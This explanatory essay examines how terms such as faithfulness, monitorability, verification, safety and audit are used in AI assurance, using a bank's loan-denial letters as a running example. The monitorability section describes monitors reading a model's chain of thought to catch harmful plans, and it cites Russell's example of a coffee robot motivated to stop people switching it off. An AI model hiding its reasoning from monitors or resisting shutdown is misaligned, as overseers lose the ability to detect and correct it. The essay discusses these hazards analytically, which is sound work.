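Another option is to keep a disputed word and qualify it. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in explanations that language models write. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the model's answer to depend on the written reasoning, so the reasoning has to come first. If the bank's language model writes its reasons after the decision, they might have explanatory faithfulness but can't have causal faithfulness.

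They also defend "faithfulness" against Parcalabescu and Frank's suggestion that many such tests measure only self-consistency. They argue that if adding a word to the input changes the model's output, this shows that the model's reasoning depends on that word in this case, and the tester can check whether the explanation reflects that. They add that looking inside the model isn't always better. Researchers proposed a method for detecting what a model "knows" to be true from its internal activity, but others later found that it often picked up unrelated features.

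This is a reasonable defence of the word, but Siegel and colleagues also show that a test can suit its name and still be too easy to pass. An explanation that repeated the whole input would never fail the earlier word-insertion test, because it would always mention the inserted word. The bank could pass the same way by listing all four facts in every letter.

Siegel and colleagues found something close to this in practice. When the largest Llama 2 model answered common-sense questions, its explanations left out the inserted word in 24.1% of the cases where it had changed the answer, compared with 29.3% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. By this test, the common-sense explanations were more faithful. But they tended to repeat much of the question, and so mentioned inserted words whether or not they mattered. Their own measure is the correlation between how much a word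 changed the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it. By that measure, the common-sense explanations were less faithful, with a correlation of 0.083 compared with 0.411 for the other task.

Since 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have used a different term, the "monitorability" of a model's chain of thought. This means roughly how well a monitor (a person or another program) can predict something important about the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this is the property that matters for preventing severe harm while a system is running. A monitor needs the written reasoning to reveal a harmful plan, but doesn't need a full account of how the model reached every conclusion.

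Either property can occur without the other. Suppose a language model writes "applied by phone, so deny" but leaves out that a missed payment also influenced its decision. The reasoning isn't completely faithful, but a monitor looking for misuse of the application channel would still catch the problem. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model might also come to use words in ways that people don't. Its answer could then depend on its written reasoning even though no reader could tell what the model was doing.

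"Monitorability" therefore fits this purpose better than "faithfulness", and a monitor's success rate is a natural way to test it. It shouldn't replace "faithfulness" in a claim about denial letters, because an applicant is entitled to the real reasons even if a monitor would have caught any misconduct. To use the term, the bank would also have to say who or what is monitoring and what they are looking for.

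### From explanation to verification

The most radical proposal is to give up "explanation" as the goal. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by 49 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that the field put more effort into verification. Qualified experts would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to know how the system works inside. The researchers criticize explanations added to complex models after training to win users' trust, but they accept that such methods can help with tasks like debugging.

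They offer a glossary of provisional definitions and say that they don't expect the whole field to adopt it. Some entries are useful, such as those that define trust as psychological confidence in a system, and reliance as practical dependence on it because it performs consistently and people can check its outputs. A bank that wrote "our officers rely on the explanations" could use this distinction to say whether it had observed the officers' behaviour or asked about their feelings.

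Part of the paper's argument is in other glossary entries. The glossary describes explainable AI as using a second, approximate model or a set of importance scores to explain a black box. According to the glossary, if the second model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box, so the second model must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But an explanation such as "the model denies everyone who has A" can be true without covering the whole model. Proving such a statement about a large neural network may be very hard, but the definition doesn't make it impossible.

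Software engineers often use "verification" for checking that a program meets its specification, sometimes by mathematical proof. Many would call comparing predictions with real outcomes "validation". A safety engineer who read that experts had "verified" the loan model might therefore expect a proof rather than a table of default rates.

The larger issue is that Afroogh and colleagues have changed what is being assessed, as well as the word for it. Verifying the loan model's predictions would show that 70% of past applicants with a score of 0.9 defaulted. That would help the bank decide how far to rely on the model, probably more than any explanation would. But it wouldn't tell an applicant why the bank turned them down. US lenders must give the principal reasons for a denial, so the bank needs explanations as well as verification.

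### Why unclear terms survive

People keep using confusing terms when better ones are available partly because a suggestive name makes a result sound more important. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarizes Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt's account of this habit in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. Researchers coin a technical term that also has an attractive everyday meaning, and readers then accept implications that nobody has justified. For example, "reading comprehension" once described a grand challenge for AI, but researchers came to use it for performance on particular datasets, so a high score can sound like a solution to the original challenge. Similarly, "reliable explanations" would attract more readers on a vendor's website than "explanations with low drift".

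Researchers can also overload an existing technical term with a new sense. Both habits can help create new "suitcase words", which have many meanings. Lipton and Steinhardt discuss "generalization", which can mean doing well on both training and test data, but also coping with a different population or with the real world. Such words can mislead even when nobody is dishonest, because each reader can assume the sense they know.

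Words also mark membership of a community. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", a popular term for research into how neural networks work:

- research that identifies the causal mechanisms inside a model;
- any research that looks inside a model;
- work by people from one particular research community;
- all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

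Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, when most interpretability research concerned image classifiers and relied on saliency maps. He wanted to distinguish that research from his study of circuits, which are groups of components that together produce some behaviour, and the term was useful for that. Then he and others moved to language models, where other researchers had already been studying internal components for years and had occasionally used the word "mechanisms".

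The newcomers often came from outside the field because they were concerned about the dangers of AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. It became hard to separate mechanistic work from other interpretability work on technical grounds. One popular guide classed a technique as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. The community also returned to gradient-based attribution, although Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from such methods.

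By then the label brought practical benefits. Charities had given millions in grants, many students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and established researchers began using the term to show they were part of the conversation. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe these incentives with some humour.

Olah has confirmed their account of why he coined the term. Their account of how it spread relies more on anecdotes and social media posts, and they sort researchers into communities by background and professional contacts. This evidence can't show how common each meaning is, but it does show that a word can reveal something about its user that a definition would leave out. Telling a community that its label is imprecise may have little effect if people use it to find colleagues, students and money.

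### Keep, qualify or coin

A bank has fewer reasons than a research community to defend a label. It should keep a contested word when a law or contract uses it, or when nearly all its readers already understand the word as intended. Readers can then connect the claim to what they know, and people searching for the topic will find it.

When readers use a word in several ways, it is usually better to add a qualifier. But people can easily drop it when summarizing, shortening "explanatory faithfulness" to "faithfulness". Qualifiers can also introduce new ambiguities, as can replacement terms. Siegel and colleagues prefer "transparency" to "interpretability" for models that people can understand directly, because researchers use "interpretability" in several ways. That works for their audience, but EU lawyers use "transparent" to mean that people are given meaningful information, so the bank's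 legal department could misread it.

A new word makes sense if no existing one describes the property and the document will use it often. "Soundiness" was worth introducing because anyone who used it was expected to state the exceptions. But every reader has to learn a new word, and the history of "mechanistic" suggests that its meaning may not last once it becomes popular.

None of these choices will fix a bad test. Shanklin and colleagues traced disagreements about faithfulness to rival concepts, incomplete specifications and measurement errors. Careful wording can help with the first two, but not with measurement errors. An auditor who has drawn letters from only one branch, for example, needs to collect letters from other branches as well.

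### Rewriting "our explanations are reliable"

Before choosing an adjective, the bank can write down five things:

1. **The object.** Is the claim about the letters, the software that writes them or the service that sends them?
2. **The property.** What exactly is good about it, in words that an applicant would understand?
3. **The conditions.** Which version, which applicants and what period does the claim cover?
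4. **The test.** What did the bank do, how many cases did it check and what result would have counted as failure?
5. **The exclusions.** What might a reader assume that the test didn't show?

If the answers fit into two or three sentences, the bank may not need the word "reliable". Here are three claims it might have meant by "our explanations are reliable", with invented results.

**The reasons are true.** "Every reason in our denial letters is true of version 3 of the loan model. Twelve combinations of the four facts lead to a denial, and we compared the letter for each one with the scoring rule. We did not check whether the letters give all the reasons, or how well the model predicts defaults."

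**The reasons are stable.** "Version 3 of our explanation software gives the same reasons each time it explains the same denial. We ran it 100 times with different random seeds on each of the twelve combinations that lead to a denial, and the reasons for each combination never changed. This does not show that the reasons are true."

**The letters arrive.** "Our letter service sent all 3,000 denial letters due in September within one day. If failures are independent and conditions stay the same, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is one letter in 1,000. We did not check what the letters said."

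An auditor would care most about the claim that the reasons are true, a programmer about stability and an operations manager about delivery. The bank can make all three claims in one report if it supports each with its own evidence. But our applicant's debts were enough to deny the application, and a letter that said only "a missed payment added 0.3 to your score" could still pass all three tests. If the bank wants to promise that its letters tell people why it turned them down, it has to make that a fourth claim and test it separately.

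## Using the terms in an AI assurance case

The bank wants to open its assurance case with this sentence: "The reasons given to denied applicants are faithful in at least 99.9% of cases, with 95% confidence." Its clerks have checked 2,995 randomly drawn letters and passed all of them, which is the smallest sample with no failures that would support those two percentages. But the calculation doesn't establish whether the clerks looked for the right mistakes, or whether all readers will understand the sentence the same way.

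### From a test report to a claim

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method for building assurance cases and applies it to an example much like the bank's. In that example, engineers run random tests on a critical system, as the nuclear industry sometimes does, to show that it will rarely fail when needed. The bank's system is needed at each denial, and it fails if the letter gives unfaithful reasons.

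A case built this way is a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. A writer who can't make a step deductive has to mark the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect the writer to search for "defeaters", their term for objections that would invalidate a step, and to record what happened to each one.

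Their first draft goes straight from the test report to the reliability claim. They then notice that this step both establishes what happened in the tests and infers how reliable the system is, so they split it. "The system passed N tests" becomes a separate claim, and a second step uses a statistical model to infer reliability from it. The second step needs a side claim that the model is valid and that the engineers applied it properly. For the bank, this would mean showing that the clerks drew the letters independently from all its denial letters, and that nobody changed the software in the meantime.

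Next they ask whether the evidence would look different if the system were unreliable. "Passed N tests" would not, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count. They therefore change the claim to N successive successes and no other failures. The bank should do the same, because "2,995 letters passed" would still be true if the clerks had checked 3,100 and set aside 105 that they found confusing.

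Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure for this kind of question. If e is the evidence and c is the claim, then

weight of evidence = [P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] / [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

The result is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and negative if it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to the test oracle, which is whatever decides if a test result is right. The bank's oracle is its clerks and their checklist. Suppose the clerks graded a practice batch perfectly, which good clerks would do 90% of the time and poor ones 30%. The weight of this evidence for the claim that the clerks are good is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. But if the practice letters came from an older product that didn't consider debts, good and poor clerks might have done equally well, and the weight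 would then be 0 despite the perfect score. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend judging the weight informally, in terms such as "low" or "high", and don't insist on numbers.

### Reliability, confidence and soundness

In the bank's sentence, "faithful in at least 99.9% of cases" is a claim about reliability, and "95% confidence" accounts for the chance that the sampled cases were unrepresentative. The sentence doesn't mention whether the test and the argument are sound. Bloomfield and Rushby's example requires a sound oracle, a sound test procedure and proof that the tested software is the software in use. It also needs a side claim that nothing else could undermine the test.

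A weak oracle can do a lot of damage without changing the 95%. Suppose the clerks notice only a fraction d of the wrong letters. Their clean sample limits the rate of errors they would notice to one in 1,000, so the limit on all errors is

0.001 / d

If the clerks notice half of the wrong letters, the bank can claim 99.8%, and if they notice a tenth, it can claim only 99%. If they never notice a letter that leaves out a debt, the sample sets no limit on how common that mistake is. The bank could measure how many wrong letters the clerks catch by planting letters with known errors among the real ones.

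Bloomfield and Rushby also show how to include these doubts in the calculation, using experts' estimates of how likely the oracle and the test procedure are to be sound. But those estimates may be inaccurate, and the experts might not give the same ones again. Bloomfield and Rushby say experts can seldom credibly supply everything the calculation needs. Planting bad letters is probably a better use of the bank's time.

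Even a sound test gives only limited assurance about future performance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. By the same reasoning, after 2,995 letters without an error, the bank has about an even chance that the next 2,995 will all be right. A result of "99.9%, with 95% confidence" therefore does not mean that next month's letters will almost certainly all be right.

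Knowing how the system works can improve these odds. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if its design and analysis have already made assessors 95% confident that it has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours likely. This 95% is assurance confidence, not the statistical confidence in the bank's sentence. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the reasoning applies to machine learning, because nobody can say in enough detail why a trained model works. It could apply to the bank's explanation software, which has to handle only sixteen combinations of facts.

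The bank could also add a simple program that compares each letter with the scoring rule and blocks any that don't match. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard. They contrast a "dependability" perspective, which means relying on guards and trusting the AI as little as possible, with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which means trying to assure the AI itself. With a guard, the bank would need to assure a few lines of ordinary code. This won't work for most large neural networks, because nobody has a short rule for the guard to use.

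### One sentence, three readers

Suppose the bank shows its sentence to a machine-learning researcher, a safety engineer and a lawyer. All three could accept it, for different reasons.

| | Machine-learning researcher | Safety engineer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faithful" | The reasons do well on a chosen metric | The letter does not mislead an applicant in a harmful way | The letter accurately gives the principal reasons |
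| "99.9% of cases" | The share of test cases that pass | The chance that a letter is right in normal use | Up to one applicant in 1,000 got a defective letter |
| "95% confidence" | A statistical limit based on the sample | How far the whole case justifies belief | How sure the bank is that it complies |
| Evidence still missing | Whether other metrics agree | What harm a wrong letter does, and whether the software has changed since the test | Whether the stated reasons are the principal ones, and what the bank does about wrong letters |

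These are plausible readings, though a particular researcher or lawyer might read the sentence differently. The difference between them can be large. Suppose the researcher tests each reason by removing one fact at a time and checking whether the score falls. Suppose also that one denied applicant in ten has both of the debt indicators and a missed payment, while the rest have only one debt indicator. For that one in ten, as for the applicant in the running example, only the missed payment passes the test, so the software names nothing else. Every letter satisfies the researcher, but the lawyer would object to 10% of them because they leave out the debts. The letters are therefore 100% faithful in the researcher's sense and 90% faithful in the lawyer's, and collecting more letters won't remove the difference.

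The bank could replace its sentence with a longer statement:

"Our letters list every debt indicator that was enough for a denial and nothing that the model ignored. We drew 2,995 of this year's letters at random and found no errors. Our clerks also caught all 100 faulty letters that we planted to test them. If the draws were independent and the clerks miss nothing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is one letter in 1,000. We send a corrected letter whenever we find a mistake."

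The researcher can now see which property the clerks tested, and the engineer can see how good the clerks are. The lawyer still has to decide whether one defective letter in 1,000 is legally acceptable, because sampling can't answer that question.

### Different words for the same tests

Software testers and machine-learning researchers often do similar work under different names. A researcher may use "labels" or "ground truth" for what a tester calls an oracle. The two groups can also mean different things by "validation". A researcher's validation set is usually data kept aside for choosing between versions of a model. For Bloomfield and Rushby, validation means showing that the requirements, if met, would make the system dependable in its surroundings. Verifying that the system meets those requirements is a separate job.

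For the bank, validation in the engineers' sense means checking whether "every stated reason is true" is the right requirement for a letter. The letter that names only a missed payment shows that this requirement isn't enough. A researcher could truthfully report that the software was "validated on 5,000 cases" even if nobody had checked whether the requirement was right.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US report on bringing machine learning and safety engineering together, describes verification as "validating that the system meets specified requirements and behaves as intended". Most readers will understand that, but it uses "validating" to define verification, so an engineer who needs separate evidence for each could not use it to sort the bank's files. The report defines reliability as performing well under controlled and expected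 conditions. It uses "robustness" for conditions slightly outside the normal range and "resilience" for unexpected ones. By these definitions, the letters could be reliable even if they were wrong whenever a data feed failed.

Beyond a shared glossary, the National Academies want a new engineering discipline in which machine-learning researchers think about whole systems and safety engineers take account of what is distinctive about machine learning. This seems right for the bank as well, because someone would still have to do the validation after the researcher had learned from a glossary what "validation" means to an engineer.

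### Is a system safe if it does what people want?

People disagree more deeply about "safety". The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes two groups that work on "AI safety". Safety engineers set requirements for real systems and gather evidence that the systems meet them. The other group began with concerns about future AI that might outperform people. One of its central problems is alignment, or how to give machines the goals we intend.

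In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have confused alignment with safety. To an engineer, a system requirement describes what a system should do to satisfy somebody's needs, and Khlaaf classes alignment with human values as one. Safety means preventing harm, including harm from a system that does exactly what its owners want. In her example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this every time and still cause a crash, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross into a lane if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve sharply.

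The bank might want short letters that produce few complaints. Software that gave vague reasons could satisfy the bank while denying applicants the chance to correct mistakes in their records. If the bank called the software "safe" because it worked as intended, it would be ignoring the software's possible harm to applicants. This is the strongest part of Khlaaf's argument, and an assurance case can address it by listing possible harms separately from what the owner wants.

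One reply is that human values cover more than the owner's wishes. Most people value not being harmed, so a system that hurt bystanders wouldn't be aligned with human values. Khlaaf anticipates this and says that even well-intentioned systems need risk assessments, because they are complex and can fail in unknown ways. That is a good reason to think alignment isn't enough for safety, but a weaker reason for her further claim that alignment shouldn't count as part of safety at all.

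The York article gives a counterexample from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. This hazard comes from a badly chosen goal, and a safety engineer would have to list the hazard and look for a way to control it, such as better alignment. For systems like this, alignment can therefore be a safety measure as well as a requirement.

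Khlaaf also proposes a remedy borrowed from self-driving cars. She suggests that developers state a system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and assess its risks within those conditions. The bank's domain might be personal loans to single applicants, using version 3 of the model. An auditor who found a joint application in the sample would know that the claim didn't cover it.

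### Two schools of safety cases

A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) distinguishes the assurance school, which developed safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, from an alignment school that adopted them for the most capable AI systems, mostly since 2024. Developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the alignment school's work in their safety policies.

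Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise when the alignment school makes its safety case. The assurance school starts a safety case when design begins and maintains it until the system is retired, whereas the alignment school has concentrated on the decision to release a finished model, which it argues is safe because tests have found no dangerous abilities or behaviour. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, where engineers test how an engine copes with bird strikes, but the case for its safety also depends on decisions they made throughout its design.

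On release day, the assurance case for the bank's letters might consist of the 2,995 clean letters. An assurance engineer would also want to know why the designers expected the software to handle two overlapping debts, what triggers a new test and who investigates complaints.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how some newer cases are built. One includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for how the evidence supports that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby found a similar fault in their own first draft and fixed it by adding the missing step. Another influential paper recommends reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

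A paper by Bowen and others, for example, describes a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard as requiring evaluators only to confirm one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues reply that military systems are evaluated until they are retired. They suspect that Bowen's group got its idea of a safety case from the alignment school, but acknowledge that they can't be sure. If they are right, the alignment school borrowed the term, changed how it was used, and led Bowen's group to reject the original concept for a fault it didn't have.

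The alignment school can answer some of these criticisms. Feakins and colleagues accept that several of its papers discuss training and monitoring after release, though they find the treatment thin. A case limited to the release decision can also be useful, since somebody has to make that decision. Feakins and colleagues argue that if the newer cases don't use the older methods, they can't rely on the older industries' record for credibility. That is fair, but it is an objection to the name and the credit that comes with it. They also say that the testing methods could form an important part of a fuller evaluation.

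### What does ambiguity cost?

The sources here offer little measurement of whether unclear words waste time and cause mistakes, though it seems obvious that they do. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use methods that are too weak, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others who need them. They warn that "safety", "security", "hazard", "confidence", "risk" and "model" have different meanings in different communities. They write from long experience with critical systems, but they don't count how often a misunderstood word has led to a bad decision.

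Their closest thing to data comes from aviation, where they report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. The failures they describe came from the requirements or the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. This suggests that deciding what to require is harder than checking that a system meets the requirements, so the bank should worry more about defining "faithful" than about checking its arithmetic. But the evidence doesn't show that ambiguous words caused the accidents, since engineers can agree on every definition and still overlook a hazard.

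Expert opinion gives some support for working on terminology. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked projects that could improve the security of AI. They started with interviews and a list of 60 ideas, then held a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added more and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and two researchers searched for existing work. The formula was

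cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

Adding 1 to the number of existing efforts shares the credit equally between them and the new project. A standard taxonomy, meaning an agreed set of terms and how they relate, came ninth in the published list of the most cost-effective projects. Its raw score ranked tenth, but the list leaves out a higher-scoring auditing project that was already among the ten most important.

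The ranking depends heavily on how Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings. To reflect the wording of the scoring guide, they changed ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The taxonomy's average importance was 15.20, with a standard deviation of 28.62. Only one set of ratings fits both figures, in which ten people gave it one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the person who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, its importance would have been 6.2, and its cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 0.51 to about 0.21. The project in eleventh place scored 0.48, so the taxonomy would have dropped out of the top ten.

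Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their panels were small and that the conversion may exaggerate extreme ratings. "Cost" in their formula means the effort of producing a taxonomy, so the ranking doesn't measure how much harm confusion does now. The ranking shows that most of a small group of experts thought clearer language was fairly important, and that a modest project might help. The project was about AI security in general, so its value for claims about explanations is a further guess.

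The paper also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organizations expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. Unclear terms may contribute to this gap in practice, but so might a lack of money, staff or interest.

Khlaaf and the National Academies also rely on argument and professional judgement. Feakins and colleagues go further and name papers they think misuse the older methods, but they don't estimate how much work this has wasted. In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed assurance case, define the disputed words for only one group, and compare how many flaws each group found and how long it took. The bank could try a small version with its own reviewers before paying for a company-wide glossary.

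### Remedies on trial

Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping a glossary that is updated as usage changes, holding workshops where different communities compare definitions, and surveying how people use the main terms. They also want researchers to test whether new definitions improve understanding. They warn against standardizing too early, because some disputes about words are really disputes about ideas. Khlaaf's disagreement with alignment researchers is partly about ideas. A glossary could record that the two sides use "safety" differently, but it couldn't settle whether a system that does what people want still needs a separate hazard analysis.

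To remove ambiguity while building the case, a writer using Assurance 2.0 attaches a description to each claim and considers what would defeat it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, arguing that the main claim is false. A countercase for the bank might begin with an applicant whose letter omitted a debt, and would quickly show that people disagreed about what "faithful" meant. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and managers to use these ideas, but were still planning to evaluate the method.

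Another proposal is about the word "audit". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to check the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable AI systems. So that readers know how far to trust the results, they propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors rely on |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, with the company's own statements taken largely at face value |
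| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Mainly evidence they gather themselves, including internal records and staff interviews |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the models and authority to examine anything of concern |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks designed to detect deliberate deception |

The January 2026 proposal described only AAL-1 as achievable immediately. It forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year and that the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

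The levels describe how confident the auditor is in the findings, whether those findings are good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Safety engineers might easily misread the levels because they already use Safety Integrity Levels, also numbered 1 to 4, to specify how dependable a safety function must be. A company that advertised "AAL-3" without the findings would tell customers how thorough the audit was, but not what it found.

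Brundage and colleagues learned late in their work that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and that "AAL" also stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a computer security term. They kept the name and disclosed the clash in a footnote. They also acknowledge that an AAL-1 assessment wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards, although they treat it as the starting point for auditing AI.

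That admission matters more as audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 take effect. If a law or contract requires an "audit" without specifying how thorough it must be, a company could commission a three-week test that relies on the company's own statements, while the public assumes the audit involved months of independent investigation. Stating the level would show the difference, provided the findings and their conditions appear beside it. Brundage and colleagues want those findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

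The scheme is for leading AI companies, but the bank's auditor could borrow the idea. "The bank chose the letters and told us which software produced them" describes a much weaker audit than "we drew the letters from the bank's live system and confirmed the software version ourselves". Even if both auditors check 2,995 letters and report 95% confidence, only the second has ruled out that the bank picked the letters it wanted them to see.
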